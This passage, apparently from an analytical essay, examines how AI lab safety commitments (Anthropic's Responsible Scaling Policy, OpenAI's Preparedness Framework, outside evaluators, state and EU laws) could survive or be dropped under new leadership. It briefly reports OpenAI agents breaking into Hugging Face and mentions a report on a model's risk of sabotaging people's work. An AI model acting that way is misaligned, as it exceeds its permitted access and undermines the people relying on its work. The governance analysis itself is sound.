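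Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the details and says it generally keeps employment matters private. That may be proper, but it means other employees can't tell either. Korbak had earlier written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. A colleague who had taken this as proof that critics were safe now has to decide whether Korbak lost his job for leaking or for criticising. If she can't tell, she may no longer be confident enough of her managers' support to report a problem, even if OpenAI had good reason to fire all three.

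### Departures at other labs

The most senior safety leader known to have left Anthropic in 2026 is Mrinank Sharma, who ran safeguards research. He wrote in his February resignation letter that "the world is in peril" (Intelligibberish, *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us*, 2026). Two other researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, left that autumn, and Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's co-founders still controlled the company when it went public in November.

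At xAI, by contrast, the people who left included two founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, who resigned in February. Elon Musk, whose wishes decided what the company did, kept control. Intelligibberish argues that the people who left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that month no longer trusted their companies to put safety before growth. But some of them gave no reason for leaving and may simply have wanted a different job.

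Three Google DeepMind researchers, Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, also left in the autumn, according to Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato*. Researchers were leaving labs still run by their founders in the same weeks, so these departures may not be connected to Demis Hassabis's move in August.

Some departing researchers take their norms with them. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic, much as teachers from the Lord Byron school went on to lead other schools. The industry may therefore have lost less than OpenAI did.

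### What outsiders can see

People who resign in protest are a poor sample of a lab's employees. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, and 20 of them think it has become careless. During the year, ten of those 20 resign, and five of the ten publish their reasons. Eight of the other 80 also leave, without saying anything about safety. All five who spoke publicly think the lab is careless, although only a fifth of its researchers thought so at the start of the year.

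The lab's own staff survey would be misleading in the opposite direction. After these departures, 72 of the remaining 82 researchers (88%) think the lab is careful, up from 80%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the lab has done nothing differently.

People who leave a lab without criticising it may still be dissatisfied with its approach to safety. Sutskever helped lead the attempt to remove Altman, but by January 2025 he still hadn't publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety (Nolan, 2025). Others may say nothing because they own shares or want to work in the industry again.

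Many worried people also stay. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to slow the development of AI, and she guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading labs. A petition reaches people who haven't resigned, so it usefully supplements protest letters, but signers don't necessarily think their own employer is careless.

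Outsiders would learn more by watching what a lab does. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, which Korbak had feared it would drop. Critics say the access is much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI said that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them.

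One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Its reports could still provide an outside description of how a lab behaved while its founder was in charge, which research on AI labs has lacked. To measure whether safety norms lasted, Apollo or a similar organisation would have to examine the same things again after Altman left.

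## Which safety commitments at AI labs could a successor drop?

If Altman left OpenAI, the next chief executive would inherit some safety commitments that OpenAI wrote into its own policies, some that Altman made in public, and some that lawmakers imposed. How easily the successor could drop one depends on who can change it, who checks whether the company keeps it, and what the company loses by breaking it. The table shows where OpenAI and its main competitors stood in early December 2026.

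| Commitment | Who can change it | Who checks | What a breach costs | Does it bind a new chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Its board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mostly Anthropic, with a yearly outside review of procedure | Mainly reputation | Until the board changes it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | An internal advisory group and a board committee | Mainly reputation | Partly: executives can reject the group's advice, but the committee can stop a release |
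| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google | Mostly Google | Mainly reputation | Until Google changes it |
| Promises to let in outside evaluators | The company, once any contract ends | The evaluators | Reputation, and perhaps a contract dispute | Only while a contract lasts |
| The EU's AI Act | EU lawmakers | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | Yes |
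| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | State legislatures, or Congress by overriding them | State officials, plus auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines, up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York | Yes, in New York from January 2027 |
| The White House accord | The companies that signed it | Auditors and board committees | Nothing in law | No |

### Who can rewrite a lab's own policy?

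Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how the company judges whether its models could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about that risk. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A new chief executive therefore couldn't rewrite the policy alone. But Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so staff who disagreed might have no time to object.

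The trust has more power over some decisions made under the policy than over the policy itself. Suppose Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model, largely because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway. The trust and the board must then both approve Anthropic's risk report, a published assessment of how dangerous its models are. But the board could delete this requirement without the trust's approval, as long as it consulted the trust first. The trust elects most of the board, so it could try to appoint directors who would restore the requirement.

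A successor might not need to change the wording to drop a commitment. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is good enough. Their decision depends largely on what they count as a "strong argument" that a catastrophe is unlikely, and a chief executive in a hurry may be easier to convince.

Anthropic has also made smaller changes that affect who could notice a problem. Before July 2026, all staff with ordinary security clearance were entitled to read the complete risk reports. Version 3.4 guarantees complete copies to at least 200 employees, and the rest get copies with a few passages removed. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is reasonable, but fewer people can now tell whether the public version omits something important.

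OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier needs adequate safeguards before release. One that could open up entirely new routes also needs them during development, according to OpenAI's announcement of these levels.

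OpenAI introduced the levels in April 2025, while Altman was in charge, and loosened the framework in another way at the same time. It had promised not to release any model above "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

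Google DeepMind's framework deserves particular attention because the lab's founder has already stepped down as chief executive. A researcher could compare what the lab did under the framework before August 2026 with what it does under Koray Kavukcuoglu. Comparing only the framework's wording would reveal much less.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of conditional promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further, and it would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

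The pledge always had an exception. In the first version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The second version broadened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI models, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate.

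On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, and then only for as long as it believes its lead is significant. The second is when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

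Suppose the rocket company had promised to stop launching until it fixed a dangerous valve, unless a competitor was already flying with a worse valve. Under a policy like Anthropic's new one, it would keep launching unless it was well ahead or its competitors had fixed their valves. Both policies take competitors into account, but the new one no longer requires the company to stop by default.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than firm commitments. In April it clarified that it could still choose to pause in other circumstances.

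### Why Anthropic said it changed its mind

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) also said that its danger thresholds had turned out much less clear than it expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the danger was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the danger was high. Anthropic had supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Such unclear results would give other companies and governments little reason to join a pause.

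Some of the safeguards Anthropic would need later might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company could have kept the pledge by defining future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

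Williams and Freund add that the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could lead to enormous expense or a pause. That incentive was relevant on 10 February, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic also said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one.

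The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid the threshold. It had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, which partly met what the threshold would have required. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company dropped a threshold because it was badly designed or because it was about to apply.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

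Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Its critics replied that its employees had encouraged people to treat the pledge as binding. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that employees told him so more than a dozen times. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly scolded a sceptic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated those conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

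Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company responsible for breaking its word. thezvi took a similar view, preferring an open change to a quiet breach later, but concluded that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". This matters for succession because employees who joined Anthropic partly for the pledge now know that its leaders can withdraw the next one too.

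Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted that the company was giving up much. She said it was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She also said it had always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about harm from current products.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but became more positive after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred honesty about that to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the risk reports, because these cover some models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released. They still worry that admitting serious danger in a published report won't alarm the public and governments as much as a pause would. Other companies might also copy the weaker promise but not the reports.

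Anthropic's argument about competitors is strong if a careless competitor is close behind, but it is a weaker reason to give up the pledge in advance, since the old exception already covered much of that situation. The company might reply that people would trust it even less if it invoked an exception on the day it wanted to release a dangerous model. Both arguments are plausible, but after February a decision to pause depended more on the judgement of whoever was in charge.

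### A founder can drop a norm too

Anthropic's founders were still running the company when it withdrew the pledge, so a founder's presence doesn't by itself preserve a safety norm. Semafor reports that an executive explained the withdrawal by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Any chief executive would have faced the same pressure from competitors.

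Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, according to thezvi. But he had helped develop the idea of such policies before he joined, so he already knew the old norm. He concluded that binding promises were harder to get right than he had thought.

A founder may find it easier than a successor to drop a pledge like this. When Amodei's company changes a policy made under him, he can claim to know what it was meant to achieve. If a hired chief executive made the same change a year after Amodei left, employees might see it as proof that the company had abandoned his values. A nervous successor might leave the pledge in place, much as start-ups made fewer major changes after their founders died. The wording would then survive, but the company might no longer be willing to pause.

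Anthropic's leaders were still taking risks for their principles. In the same week, the company was resisting Pentagon pressure to let the military use its models however it saw fit (CP24, 2026). thezvi credited the company for this, and said he had more hope for a stand that a lab takes now than for one it promises to take later.

He also promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The slowdown Amodei announced that September may or may not meet that test. If Anthropic slowed down because its chief executive thought it was right, and not because its policy required it, his successor could decide otherwise without breaking any rule.

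### Promises that leaders made in person

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, whether or not its competitors did the same. He called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate, neither of which Anthropic could do alone. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and pledged that OpenAI would match the promise about evaluators.

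A personal promise like this depends on the reputation of the person who made it. Altman would be embarrassed if reporters asked why he had broken his word, but a successor could reply that OpenAI's circumstances had changed and that Altman had made the promise. The risk of embarrassment may not be enough to make even a founder keep a promise, since OpenAI under Altman reportedly gave the Superalignment team far less computing power than it had promised.

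OpenAI has since turned part of Altman's pledge into contracts. A new chief executive would inherit the agreements it signed in November, but they may not last long. When Apollo Research's four-month placement ended, for example, a successor could decline to renew it without dismissing anyone or announcing a change of policy.

Anthropic could make Amodei's promise harder to drop by adding it to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The July version, which came out before his essay, requires outside review only when the trust asks for it, or when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the danger themselves.

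The policy's rules for those reviewers would be a useful starting point for rules on evaluators working inside Anthropic. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewers can publish criticism of the company as long as they don't disclose confidential information. If similar rules covered the evaluators, a successor who wanted to remove them would need the board to change the policy in public.

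### Rules from outside the company

A new chief executive can't change safety duties that are set by law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach them.

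Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028.

Laws like these can make a company's promises enforceable, but the company still writes many of those promises. Under California's law, the state could seek a fine if a successor ignored a covered framework. But a successor who first persuaded the board to replace it with a weaker one that still met the legal requirements would mainly have to explain why. This is similar to the default rules that Wallis described on building sites, except that here one party can rewrite the rule before a dispute begins.

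The labs have also separated some of their legal duties from their voluntary promises. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. A successor could most easily abandon these extra practices, because regulators may have no power to enforce them.

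The size of the fine matters too. Suppose a lab has revenue of $40 billion a year and could gain $200 million by skipping a month of testing that the law requires. The largest possible EU fine would be 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion. If only the fine mattered, skipping the tests would be profitable as long as the chance of receiving it was below

$200 million ÷ $1.2 billion ≈ 17%

New York's largest fine, $3 million, equals about 40 minutes of this lab's revenue, so it wouldn't deter the lab even if the lab were certain to be fined. The law would still matter, because directors of a Delaware company breach their duty if they knowingly let it break the law for profit, however small the fine. An employee who objects to a plan can also point out that it is illegal, which is a stronger argument than saying the founder wouldn't have liked it.

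A successor could drop the White House accord, because it is voluntary and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Nvidia has since changed its chief executive, so it will be an early test of whether a company keeps such a promise under a new leader.

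### The case against relying on written rules

Written rules go out of date quickly because AI changes so fast. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, its models were mostly used through a chat window, but within three years they could operate computers and carry out long tasks on their own. The company has also struggled to define when AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. It introduced a new definition in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. A rule that a successor couldn't change might force the company to spend its time on outdated dangers.

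A company can also follow a rule without achieving its purpose. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews Anthropic's compliance with Anthropic's safety policy, but it checks only whether the company followed the main procedures, not whether its decisions were safe. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushed tests were worse. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but a company can also improve its compliance record by relaxing the rule.

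Laws are harder to relax than a lab's own commitments, but legislators can repeal or weaken them. Anthropic complained in February that governments had come to prioritise competitiveness and growth over safety. Unlike a founder's convictions, laws can change with an election, and a successor who wanted weaker rules might find allies in Congress.

A safety rule can be useful even if the lab later drops it. Anthropic says its old policy made it develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Putting the pledge in writing also let outsiders see when Anthropic withdrew it. If Amodei had privately told colleagues that he would pause when necessary, and then changed his mind, outsiders would have had no old wording to compare with the new and no published reasons to criticise.

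Rules about who decides also go out of date more slowly than rules about technology. The powers that Executive Order 12344 gave the head of the Navy's reactor programme remained useful as reactors changed. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. Neither commitment depends on predicting what the next model will be able to do.

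A company could also make its rules harder to weaken than to strengthen. The rocket company might let its board tighten the launch rules immediately, but require 90 days' notice and the launch-safety officer's consent to relax them. The same requirement would have to cover changes to the amendment procedure, or a successor could delete it. The board could still replace a rule that had become useless, but a new chief executive couldn't relax the rules the day before a launch, and engineers would have three months to object.
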